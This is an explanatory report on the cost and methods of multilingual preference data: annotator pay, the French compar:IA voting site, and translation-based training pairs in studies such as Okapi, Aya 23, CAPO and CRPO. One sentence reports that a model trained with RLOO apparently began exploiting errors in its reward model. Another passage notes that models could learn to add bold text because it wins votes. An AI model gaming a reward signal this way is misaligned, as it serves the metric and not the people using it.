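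Zhang and colleagues explain why the dataset does not fully represent its five countries. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the annotation software. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 people corrected much of the imbalance in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education. All annotators also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff needed to read their explanations.

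### A formula for the cost

One can divide the cost of a project into a part that each language requires regardless of size and a part that grows with the number of judgements:

$$C = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[F_\ell + n_\ell\,a_\ell\,(t_\ell\,w_\ell + c_\ell)\Big]$$

For each language $\ell$, $F$ is the fixed cost of recruiting, guidelines, training and tests, $n$ is the number of samples, and $a$ is the number of annotators per sample. Each judgement takes $t$ hours at an hourly wage $w$, and checking it costs $c$.

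A project with 10,000 samples, three annotators per sample, 10 minutes per judgement and pay of $15 an hour would need 30,000 judgements, or 5,000 hours of work. Each judgement would cost $2.50 in wages, so the total without checking would be $75,000 plus the fixed cost $F$. Covering 13 languages at that size would cost $975,000 plus 13 separate fixed costs. If checking added 50 cents per judgement, the total would rise by $15,000 per language.

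Ten minutes may be too low an estimate. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average multilingual item had about 2,100 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,150 characters each. In a Latin script, the annotator would read roughly 700 words before rating ten qualities and writing several explanations. If annotators only had to choose the better response, the work could be much faster, but there would be less evidence that they had read both.

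The fixed cost can also be large. In Community Alignment, everyone completed ten practice tasks, each a conversation of several turns, before starting the main work. Almost one in ten of these tasks was an attention test in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed people who failed two or more. They trained annotators in groups of up to 500 from one country and language. A group could continue only once it had passed 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its audited explanations were acceptable. They removed more than 350 annotators in total.

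If 100 recruits each complete ten practice tasks, at 20 minutes per task and $15 an hour, practice alone costs $5,000. If recruitment, translation and management bring $F$ to $25,000, it adds $2.50 per sample in a set of 10,000 and $50 per sample in a set of 500, on top of $7.50 per sample in wages. Collecting small datasets in many languages therefore makes each comparison expensive.

Comparisons become less useful as models change, so a developer may need to buy new ones. Guidelines and experienced annotators remain useful if the project can keep them.

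Contracts cost more than the wages alone. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000 as on the smaller side. Data arrives in weekly batches, and buyers expect to discard more of the early ones because they are still adjusting the instructions. Vendors may discount the first batches, but they favour large customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the results, which is one reason so few human comparisons are public.

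### Why the cost rises when speakers are few

The example needs 5,000 hours of work. Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI recruits annotators, says most of its contributors work 5 to 10 hours a week. Finishing in six weeks would therefore take 83 people working 10 hours a week, or 167 working 5. Finding that many fluent speakers with reliable internet access is easy in French but may be impossible in a language with 50,000 speakers. Ten annotators working 10 hours a week would need almost a year.

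Even large projects struggle to find qualified people. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Wang and colleagues describe expert annotators as hard to recruit. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that judging a chatbot's responses takes deep knowledge of a language and culture, which exceptionally few people have for many low-resource languages. He reports that some early annotation teams had only one person per language. With one person, a project cannot measure agreement or identify outliers. Marivate writes mostly about evaluation and African languages, but preference data would have to come from the same people.

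A commercial vendor may have no annotators who speak the language. The buyer then has to find speakers through universities, radio stations or community groups, and pay the full fixed cost alone. A vendor that favours large repeat orders has little reason to build a team for a language that one research group will need once.

Checking the annotators' work also becomes harder. In both datasets, annotators explained their choices in English, and in Community Alignment this let the vendor's managers audit every language. Requiring English lowers $c$, but it excludes people who speak only the local language, who may have the most to gain from a chatbot that works in it. Without this requirement, each language needs its own auditor, drawn from the same small group of speakers.

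Dialects and spelling probably add costs too, although neither project reports them separately. If a language has two common spelling systems, the project must decide in its guidelines whether to penalise one, and speakers may not accept the decision. If three of five annotators speak the main dialect and two speak a smaller one, the outlier rule in HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three closest grades, could repeatedly discard the smaller group's grades. Marivate warns against treating disagreement as noise because doing so can erase real differences between speakers.

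Where no collection like ShareGPT exists in the language, somebody has to write the prompts. At five minutes each, 10,000 prompts take 833 hours, or $12,500 at $15 an hour. Researchers can translate English prompts instead, but the dataset then reflects English speakers' concerns. Letting annotators write their own prompts, as Community Alignment did for many of its conversations, avoids this but makes sessions longer.

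The models may also be too weak to produce anything worth comparing. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, one annotator who finds both responses invalid removes the sample. If each of three annotators does so independently with probability $p$, the share of samples that survives this rule is

$$y = (1-p)^3$$

If $p$ is 5%, 86% of the samples are usable. If it is 30%, only 34% are, and the wages for each usable sample rise from $7.50 to almost $22. Real annotators would tend to reject the same bad responses, so the loss would be smaller, but it would still be greatest in the languages where models most need to improve. Marivate cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o averaged 59% across 64 African languages. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap in some of them, but Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and these 64 are among the better resourced.

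### What annotators earn

No reliable public price list for comparisons by language seems to exist. What companies publish is mostly the pay they offer to annotators, which excludes the vendor's own costs and profit. Outlier's *Fluent in Finnish?* page offers up to $30 an hour to people in Finland, while its *Fluent in Malay?* page offers up to $11 to people in Malaysia. People in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom can earn up to $20 according to its *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* page. Applied to the 5,000 hours in the example, these rates and the ones in Community Alignment give very different wage bills:

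| Hourly rate | Where it comes from | Wages for 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | Outlier, maximum for Malay | $55,000 |
| $15 | The example | $75,000 |
| $20 | Outlier, maximum for Mandarin | $100,000 |
| $28 | Zhang and colleagues, lowest rate | $140,000 |
| $30 | Outlier, maximum for Finnish | $150,000 |
| $90 | Zhang and colleagues, highest rate | $450,000 |

Rates seem to follow local wages more than the difficulty of the language. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch reports that companies such as Outlier pay the customary rate in each country, so workers in the Global South earn far less than those in Europe or the United States. It also found a black market in European accounts, which give access to European pay. As a result, buyers of preference data may not know who is doing the comparisons. Local wages can't be the whole explanation, though, since the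 Finnish offer is higher than the Mandarin one for workers in three rich countries. Finnish speakers are scarcer, which may push up their pay, but three advertisements are too few to tell.

Workers may also earn less than the advertised rate once unpaid hours are counted. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers said Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings. Counting those hours, a language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour and a worker in Germany $7, both below their country's minimum wage. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts could be accurate if the company counts only paid hours. A report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described earlier complaints of extremely low, late and withheld payments on Remotasks,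 another Scale AI platform, which had at least 10,000 workers in the Philippines.

Low local wages might make human comparisons affordable in poorer countries. At $4 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost $20,000, and the same budget would buy almost four times as many judgements as at $15 an hour. Pay that is poor in California can be good elsewhere, and a small research group might never start if it had to match Californian rates.

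That argument is strongest where many qualified people want the work. In a small language, the limit is usually the number of qualified people, and lowering the wage doesn't increase it. Speakers who also read English, own a computer and can explain their judgements in writing are likely to have other options. If they leave, the project has to recruit and train replacements, which raises $F$. Suppose that paying $5 an hour instead of $15 made half of the judgements unusable. Each usable judgement would still cost less in wages, $1.67 instead of $2.50, but the project would need twice as many hours from the same few people and twice as much checking.

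Pay is also a question of fairness. Marivate describes communities that do intensive annotation work without proportionate pay, recognition or control over the resulting models. An annotator in a rare language has a skill that the developer can't buy elsewhere, and paying only the local minimum treats the work as unskilled. Paying well above that minimum, and paying for training and meetings too, would raise the cost in the example by tens of thousands of dollars per language. A company that buys data in $500,000 contracts can afford this, but a university group would need the money from public or charitable funders and might not be able to build the dataset without it.

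Marivate wants researchers to report how many annotators they used, who they were and what they earned. Zhang and colleagues published a range of hourly rates, while Wang and colleagues state that Translated's annotators earned at least their local minimum wage. Better reporting would help later projects estimate their budgets. Projects that can't afford to pay annotators sometimes ask the public to compare responses for free, which removes $w$ from the formula, but they still have to find enough speakers.

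## Asking the public to vote: the French government's compar:IA

Since October 2024, the French government has run a public website, compar:IA, where anyone can question two chatbots at once and say which answer they prefer. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, use it to teach people about AI models and to collect prompts and preferences in French for others to reuse. French is a high-resource language, which Joshi and colleagues put in class 5, but open comparisons in French were scarce. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, cite a figure of 1.5% for French's share of LMSYS Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They hope to use the same software for languages with much less data.

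### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to compar:IA ticks a box to allow reuse of the data and types any prompt. The site suggests some prompts, but fewer than 6% of queries use them. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, react to individual messages, or vote on the conversation as a whole. Afterwards, the site names the models and estimates how much electricity each one used. In February 2026, the site offered 104 models.

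Visitors don't need an account and receive no pay, rankings or badges. The site therefore has none of the practice tasks, attention tests or written explanations that paid projects use. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

A language model checks each conversation for personal data before publication. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. In a small language, this check would work only if the model handled the language well enough to detect a name or a medical complaint.

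### How many votes there are

Termignon and colleagues report that by 7 February 2026 the site had recorded more than 300,000 unique visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data was in French and 8.6% in English. Danish had 1,240 entries and Arabic 384. The language counts total about 401,000, so they probably refer to conversations, which can contain several prompts.

The number of votes depends on what one counts. Termignon and colleagues describe the 250,000 as votes in one place and as votes and message reactions together in another. Later figures fit the second description better:

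| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Votes, possibly including reactions | Over 250,000 |
| Mid-June | Votes on the home page counter | 226,277 |
| Mid-June | Published votes on whole conversations | 149,000 |
| Mid-June | Published reactions to single messages | 92,800 |
| Early July | French conversations with a clear winner | 137,293 |

The two published sets come from the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* and together hold about 242,000 judgements. The ministry doesn't explain on the home page why its counter was lower in June than the February figure. The last row is the most useful for training on pairs with a winner and a loser, because it leaves out ties and counts each conversation once.

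### Who pays

DINUM and the Ministry of Culture fund the project. The team includes AI experts, developers, designers and deployment specialists. Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French hosting companies Scaleway and OVH donated computing credits at first, but the project now pays for the models' answers itself, per token.

Schools and training programmes bring in many of the visitors. PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. More than 1,400 people have also registered for materials to run a workshop in which groups compare models and discuss the answers. Termignon and colleagues name the funders but don't give a total cost.

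A rough estimate suggests that generating the answers is a small part of the cost. The median response in the French votes is 691 tokens long, and the site has collected about 2.4 prompts for every vote. With two responses to each prompt, that makes about 3,300 tokens per vote. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each vote costs less than 2 cents, and 20,000 votes cost about $330. Long prompts and hidden reasoning would add to this, but the total would probably still be small compared with salaries.

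Suppose a new edition needs one coordinator, at $60,000 a year, to find partners, visit schools and answer questions from the public. If the edition collects 20,000 votes in its first year, the coordinator's salary alone comes to $3 per vote. A paid judgement in the earlier example cost $2.50 in wages, and the annotator also rated both answers and explained the choice. With 200,000 votes, the same salary would come to 30 cents per vote. Volunteers save money when there are many of them, which is a problem for languages with few speakers.

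### Would it work for a small language?

Termignon and colleagues aim for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. Based on the February figures, the French site collected about 0.83 votes per visitor. At that ratio, a site would need about 24,000 visitors to collect 20,000 votes. If only conversations with a clear winner count, the ratio falls to 0.46 at most, and the site would need at least 44,000 visitors.

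Chatbot Arena, the site whose code compar:IA first adapted, got more votes from fewer people. Arena (2024) reports that it collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or 2.8 votes per address. That ratio isn't strictly comparable with compar:IA's, because compar:IA's visitors include people who looked at the site and left. Still, a few thousand enthusiasts could supply 20,000 votes by coming back often, although the dataset would then mostly reflect their tastes.

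The number of speakers also matters. France has about 68 million people, so 300,000 visitors is about 0.44% of the population. The following estimates assume that a new edition reaches the same share of speakers and gets an average of 0.83 votes per visitor.

| Speakers | Visitors | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220 | 180 |
| 1 million | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| 6 million (about the population of Denmark) | 26,000 | 22,000 |
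| 18 million (native speakers of Somali) | 79,000 | 66,000 |

Denmark would just reach the target. A language with 50,000 speakers would get about as many votes as HelpSteer3-Preference has samples in Indonesian. Somali has enough speakers to reach the target, but the estimate assumes French levels of internet access, a government that will pay a team for several years, and a national course that sends students to the site. Many low-resource languages with millions of speakers have none of these.

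The first foreign editions are in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. According to DataEthics.eu, the Danish Agency for Digitization supports the Danish edition, at ai-arenaen.dk. The team adapted the interface to other languages in November 2025 and planned to publish a Danish dataset first. Neither the project's home page nor its entry in the registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open public software, lists a vote count for any of the three editions, so the estimate for Denmark remains untested.

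Recruiting a small group directly may be easier. *DaKultur*, a study of how well language models know Danish culture, collected 1,038 interactions from 63 native speakers of varied backgrounds. The French site's 300,000 visitors happened to produce only slightly more Danish data. The *DaKultur* participants also set tasks that required cultural knowledge, while a voting site accepts whatever people type.

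An earlier volunteer project shows that a language with few speakers can draw more contributions than one with many. OpenAssistant, an open-source effort to build a chatbot, asked people online to write prompts and replies, rate them, and rank competing replies to the same prompt. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset of about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. About 45% of the messages were in English and 27% in Spanish. Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers, had about 950 messages, while Indonesian, with around 200 million, had about 115. These are counts of messages, not comparisons, and both are too small to train a model on, but they suggest that a committed community can partly make up for having few speakers.

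### Who votes, and who may train on the votes

People choose to use compar:IA, and Termignon and colleagues think those who do are more interested in AI and digital tools than most people. Heavy use in schools has probably shaped the prompts too, since science, technology and education account for 32% of the topic labels. Because the team may publish every prompt, people are reluctant to enter confidential work. Some also write short questions to test the models instead of asking for help they need.

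The site doesn't record users' age, sex, education or region, so researchers can't rebalance the votes as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment. The published data also doesn't identify users, even by a code, so researchers can't tell whether 50 votes came from 50 people or from one. One person could cast 60 votes in an afternoon, which would make little difference among the 137,293 votes in France but would be a third of the total in an edition with 180.

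Licences further reduce what developers can use. The French state releases the datasets under its standard open licence, but responses from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, are available only for analysis and evaluation. In February 2026, 29 of the 104 models were proprietary. If the site paired all models at random with equal frequency, the share of pairs without a proprietary model would be

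$$\frac{75}{104}\times\frac{74}{103} \approx 0.52$$

DPO requires the text of both responses, so almost half the votes would be unavailable, and restrictions on open-weight models would remove more. The real share depends on how often each model appears. Developers can still generate new responses to the prompts, but then they need new judgements. An edition meant mainly to produce training data could avoid the problem by offering only models whose licences allow training, though visitors might find it less interesting without the famous models.

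### Bold text, length and vocabulary

A vote records which answer somebody preferred but not why. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines how closely the French votes follow the look and wording of the answers. Zilinskas works on compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed the text that was visible at the time of the vote in 137,293 French conversations with a clear winner, and measured each answer's formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

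To separate these features from the general quality of each model, they extended the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are overall scores for the models that wrote the two answers. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$. The results below come from the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The last column converts the odds into the chance of winning for an answer that would otherwise win half the time.

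| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

Variety of vocabulary is the proportion of different words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure nearly unrelated to the answer's length. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the separate figures for length, bold and lists are less certain. When Zilinskas and colleagues analysed the same votes using formatting alone, the figure for bold was 20.4%. It fell by almost half when they added length and language. Lists had no significant association with votes in the full analysis.

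Each of these differences is small in a single vote, but a model trained on thousands of votes could learn to use more bold text whether or not it helps the reader. Adjusting for all the features also moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the site's ranking.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one prompt and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who stop. Only 11% of the votes came after more than one prompt.

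None of this proves that formatting causes people to vote for an answer. Stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case removing the effect of formatting would also remove information about quality. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with seven benchmarks of ability, the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, but the differences were too uncertain to settle the matter. The researchers propose an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content the same.

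The study also doesn't measure fluency, the quality that a small language most needs its own speakers to judge. If a new edition will receive a few thousand votes at most, it could show every answer as plain text of similar length, so that more votes depend on the wording.

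## Making preference pairs by translation and machine ranking

English preference data is plentiful, and software can translate it. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 pairs in Somali, and each prompt with its two responses comes to 1,500 tokens. Translating them would generate 15 million tokens, which would cost $75 at the illustrative price of $5 per million used for compar:IA. In the earlier example of paid annotation, wages for the same number of pairs came to $75,000. But nobody involved in the translation has to read Somali, so bad translations may go unnoticed.

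### Okapi: 26 languages through ChatGPT

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early large attempt in *Okapi*. They took 52,000 English instructions from an existing dataset, had an OpenAI model write 106,000 more, and used ChatGPT to translate all 158,000, along with example answers, into 26 languages. Seven of these languages, including Nepali, Telugu and Kannada, each made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

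To produce comparisons in Nepali, for example, Lai and colleagues had a model fine-tuned on the translated examples write four responses to each instruction. ChatGPT translated the instruction and the responses into English, then ranked the English versions from best to worst on correctness, coherence and naturalness. They ranked the responses in English because ChatGPT worked better in that language. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so the 42,000 ranked instructions in each language yield up to 252,000 pairs.

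Translating responses into English before ranking them makes the ranking for naturalness hard to trust. If a Nepali response is correct but clumsy, ChatGPT may well turn it into smooth English, and the ranking then reflects ChatGPT's writing instead of the original. Translation usually preserves factual errors but often removes bad grammar, so rankings made this way could teach a model to give correct answers in Nepali without teaching it to write Nepali well.

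Lai and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each language and used it for reinforcement learning. They started from BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. On a translated set of school science questions, the average score rose from 31.5% to 34.0% in the high-resource languages, but only from 25.1% to 25.6% in the low-resource ones. The questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so the low-resource scores are about what guessing would give. On a test of common sense, scores rose 2.0 points in the low-resource languages and 2.8 in the high-resource ones. None of the tests measured whether a speaker would prefer the new answers.

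Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) report in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that later models with no preference training outperformed Okapi. They suspect that the translated data was the cause. The comparison can't establish that, because the later models, such as Cohere's Aya 23, also had different pretraining and instruction data. In Okapi's own experiments, the models trained on rankings generally beat those trained only on example answers, so the rankings were of some use.

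### A translated response as the loser

Dang and colleagues, mostly at Cohere's research lab, used translation to create bad examples as well as prompts. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine-translated them into the 22 other languages of Aya 23. Each prompt then received two responses. Command R+, a strong multilingual model, answered directly in the prompt's language. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and software translated its answer. A reward model from Cohere picked the better response, and the translated one lost in 91% of cases.

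A typical Turkish pair therefore has a winner that a model wrote in Turkish and a loser that was translated from English. If the losers regularly contain English idioms translated word for word, or pronouns that a Turkish writer would leave out, DPO makes the model less likely to produce them. Nobody has to define translationese, because the model learns to avoid it from thousands of examples.

The winners and losers also tend to come from different models, with most winners written by Command R+ and most losers by Command. If one model knows more, writes longer answers or uses more lists, DPO can learn that as well as the difference in wording. Separating these effects would require pairs in which a single model wrote both responses, one directly and one by way of English. Responses did get longer on a summarisation task, where the best DPO model averaged 234 tokens per response, compared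 with 138 for the original model.

The reward model also contributed less than it might seem. Someone who knew which response was the translation could predict the ranking 91% of the time without reading either. By the entropy formula used earlier for noisy labels, that leaves at most

$$H(0.91) = -0.91\log_2 0.91 - 0.09\log_2 0.09 \approx 0.44 \text{ bits}$$

per label for the reward model to add. A developer with no reward model for a language could simply mark every translated response as the loser and get nearly the same dataset.

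That shortcut may be safer than a machine ranking in a low-resource language. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between human-written text and a version of the same text that had been through machine translation. They tested 30 languages with 200 items each and presented every pair in both orders. GPT-4o showed little preference for the machine version in high-resource languages but a much stronger preference for it in low-resource languages.

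This doesn't contradict the 91% figure. Dang's translated responses came from a different model and may have lost on content, whereas these pairs had nearly the same content and differed mainly in wording. But it suggests the method could backfire in Somali or Kannada. If the ranking model scores translated wording higher, that wording ends up in the winning responses, and DPO trains the target model to produce more of it.

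### Training on one, five and 23 languages

Dang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 on four mixtures. The first had 50,000 English prompts. The second also had 50,000, with 10,000 each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. The third split 50,000 across all 23 languages, about 2,200 each. The fourth had 230,000, with 10,000 in each of the 23 languages.

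They used each mixture in two ways. DPO is an offline method that learns from the finished pairs. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, is an online method: during training, the model writes two new responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. With two responses, the RLOO update to the parameters follows

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_1 - R_2)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

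where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the bracket. If $y_1$ scores higher, the update makes it more probable relative to $y_2$, by an amount that depends on the gap in reward. RLOO uses the translated prompts but never sees the prepared pairs.

GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language. Ties were possible, so a model can win less than half the time and still be better than the original. The table shows the percentage of wins and losses. The last column averages only the languages that had no preference data.

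| Training prompts | Method | All 23 languages | Languages without preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | DPO | 43.3 won, 40.6 lost | 42.9 won, 40.9 lost |
| English, 50,000 | RLOO | 46.4 won, 38.9 lost | 46.3 won, 39.3 lost |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 43.8 won, 39.1 lost | 43.3 won, 39.5 lost |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 54.4 won, 35.8 lost | 54.9 won, 35.5 lost |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 47.0 won, 37.1 lost | – |
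| 23 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 54.0 won, 38.0 lost | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | 50.2 won, 39.0 lost | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | RLOO | 53.4 won, 37.0 lost | – |

One of the paper's main findings is that, with RLOO, training on five languages instead of one raised the win rate on unseen languages from 46.3% to 54.9%. With DPO, the same change raised it only from 42.9% to 43.3%. The averages cover 22 unseen languages after training on one language and 18 after training on five, but this probably matters little, since the RLOO average over all 23 languages rose by a similar amount.

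RLOO didn't train on the translated rejected responses, so they can't explain the largest gains. The transfer came from scoring the model's own responses in several languages. The DPO rows show that training on the pairs also improved the model, but by less, and that it depended more on having data in each language.

It is less clear whether online training is better in general. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), which also started from translated prompts, found that an online method did no better than DPO. Its DPO pairs consisted of the trained model's own responses, while Dang's came from Command and Command R+. RLOO's advantage in Dang's experiment may therefore have come more from using the model's own responses than from generating them during training.

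More data also stopped helping RLOO. In the run with 230,000 prompts, performance fell after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model. On summaries, though, with the total held at 50,000 prompts, training on 23 languages gave a higher win rate than training on five (70.7% versus 65.1%).

In these results, an "unseen" language is one for which the model had no preference data. Aya 23 had already learned all 23 languages in pretraining and again from example answers. They include Indonesian and Hebrew, which are in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, but not Swahili or Somali. The experiment shows that preferences can spread between languages a model already handles well, but it doesn't show what would happen in a language the model barely knows.

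The scoring also favoured the trained models somewhat. The reward model that guided training agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons, so a model trained to score well with one would tend to score well with the other. No speakers of the languages judged these outputs. The test prompts were translated from English, and their compilers had avoided questions tied to a particular culture or place. On a multilingual knowledge test, the average score barely changed, going from 48.2% to 48.5% with DPO and to 48.0% with RLOO.

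Averages over 23 languages hide losses in some of them. The DPO model trained on 230,000 prompts beat the original in Hindi by 57.5% to 32.0% but lost to it in Spanish by 50.0% to 39.5%. With 200 prompts per language, each language's win rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

### Corrected translations as preferences

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, object that translated preference data carries over features and biases of the source language that may not match what people prefer. They found existing human judgements in translation work instead. Translators often correct a machine's draft, and each correction is evidence that a reader of the language found fault with the draft.

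Each preference pair has a request to translate an English sentence as the prompt, the translator's corrected version as the winner and the machine's raw draft as the loser. In one German pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the translator replaced it with the German word for a traitor. The training set has 100 pairs for each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

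Some drafts need no correction, so the winner and the loser can be identical, as in another German example in the paper. Such a pair contributes nothing to DPO training, because the two logarithms in the DPO loss always cancel.

Pokharel and colleagues also changed the loss. They dropped the reference model and added a ratio:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

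The ratio should allow for the same sentence taking more tokens in some languages than in others, which affects the size of the logarithms. According to the paper, the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in the winner. In the published formula, however, it shrinks, because the logarithm of a probability is negative.

With the paper's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, suppose the logarithms are −40 for the winner and −50 for the loser. If training raises the winner's to −30, the first term rises from 1 to 2, but the second term, which contains the ratio, falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and offsets part of the improvement. The reported gains may still be real, but the explanation for them doesn't follow from the formula.

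The experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo scored Llama's answers to 80 questions in each of seven languages from 1 to 10. One baseline was SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for length.

| Training | Average | German | Chinese | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.43 | 6.55 | 7.01 | 6.85 |
| DPO | 7.09 | 7.01 | 6.60 | 6.93 | 6.71 |
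| SimPO | 6.95 | 7.25 | 6.87 | 6.72 | 6.75 |
| CAPO | 7.40 | 7.07 | 7.62 | 7.40 | 7.18 |

French and Japanese improved without any training pairs, while German got worse with 100. With so few questions per language, these differences could easily change in a second experiment. CAPO also ranked held-out corrections above raw drafts more often than DPO did, by 16% on average. This tests more directly what a model can learn from the pairs, which is how to tell a good translation from a poor one. The pairs contain no information about which advice on storing maize a person would find more helpful.

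All eight languages are fairly well resourced. The idea could suit a smaller language if a newspaper or ministry already corrects machine translations into it and keeps the drafts, since the judgements would cost almost nothing extra. But editors may leave awkward sentences alone if they are grammatical, so some translationese would remain in the preferred versions.

### Four responses in two languages

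A model trained mostly on English sometimes answers a Swahili question in English. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO) to improve language choice and answer quality together. They took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset labelled by AI models, translated them with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat, and kept 10% for testing.

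Each translated prompt then has four possible responses. Lee and colleagues rank them in a fixed order and assign values that set the distances between them. For a Swahili prompt, the translated winner comes first (9), then the English winner (7), the translated loser (5) and the English loser (4), so a good answer in English ranks above a poor one in Swahili. The values keep language choice from dominating what models learn, because early tests had shown that models learn to use the right language more easily than they learn to answer well.

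The ranking part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is $\beta\,g(y_i)$, the score for response $i$ in the DPO loss. Four responses make six pairs, and each pair contributes an ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight $\Delta_{ij}$. The weight grows with the difference between the two responses' values and also depends on how the model currently ranks the responses. A separate loss term trains the model to reproduce the translated winner.

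Lee and colleagues compared CRPO with two baselines. One combined fine-tuning with DPO on the translated and English pairs. The other, CLO, treated the response in the target language as the winner and the English one as the loser. They tested all three on Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, with 805 translated questions per language and gpt-5-chat as the judge.

In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, CRPO won between 62% and 69% of comparisons against a model that had received ordinary fine-tuning without preference training. DPO won between 53% and 66%. The results for Swahili and Bengali, again as win rates against the fine-tuned model, look very different:

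| Language | Starting model | DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Swahili | Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 44.9% | 62.2% |
| Swahili | Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 35.4% | 52.0% |
| Bengali | Llama-2-7B | 35.7% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| Bengali | Llama-3-8B | 36.9% | 33.3% | 55.7% |
| Bengali | Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 18.0% | 48.6% |

DPO on translated pairs scored below 50% in all six cases, so a developer would have done better to stop after fine-tuning. CRPO avoided most of this decline but scored above 50% in only three cases. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to unstable training when a model has too little grounding in the language.

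Their knowledge tests support this. On a four-option test in Swahili, the CRPO-trained versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 scored 25.1%, 31.8% and 37.0%, and their win rates in the table rise in the same order. Llama-2's score is about what random guessing would produce. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier point that preference data can only redirect abilities a model already has. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may be good enough at Swahili to do better.

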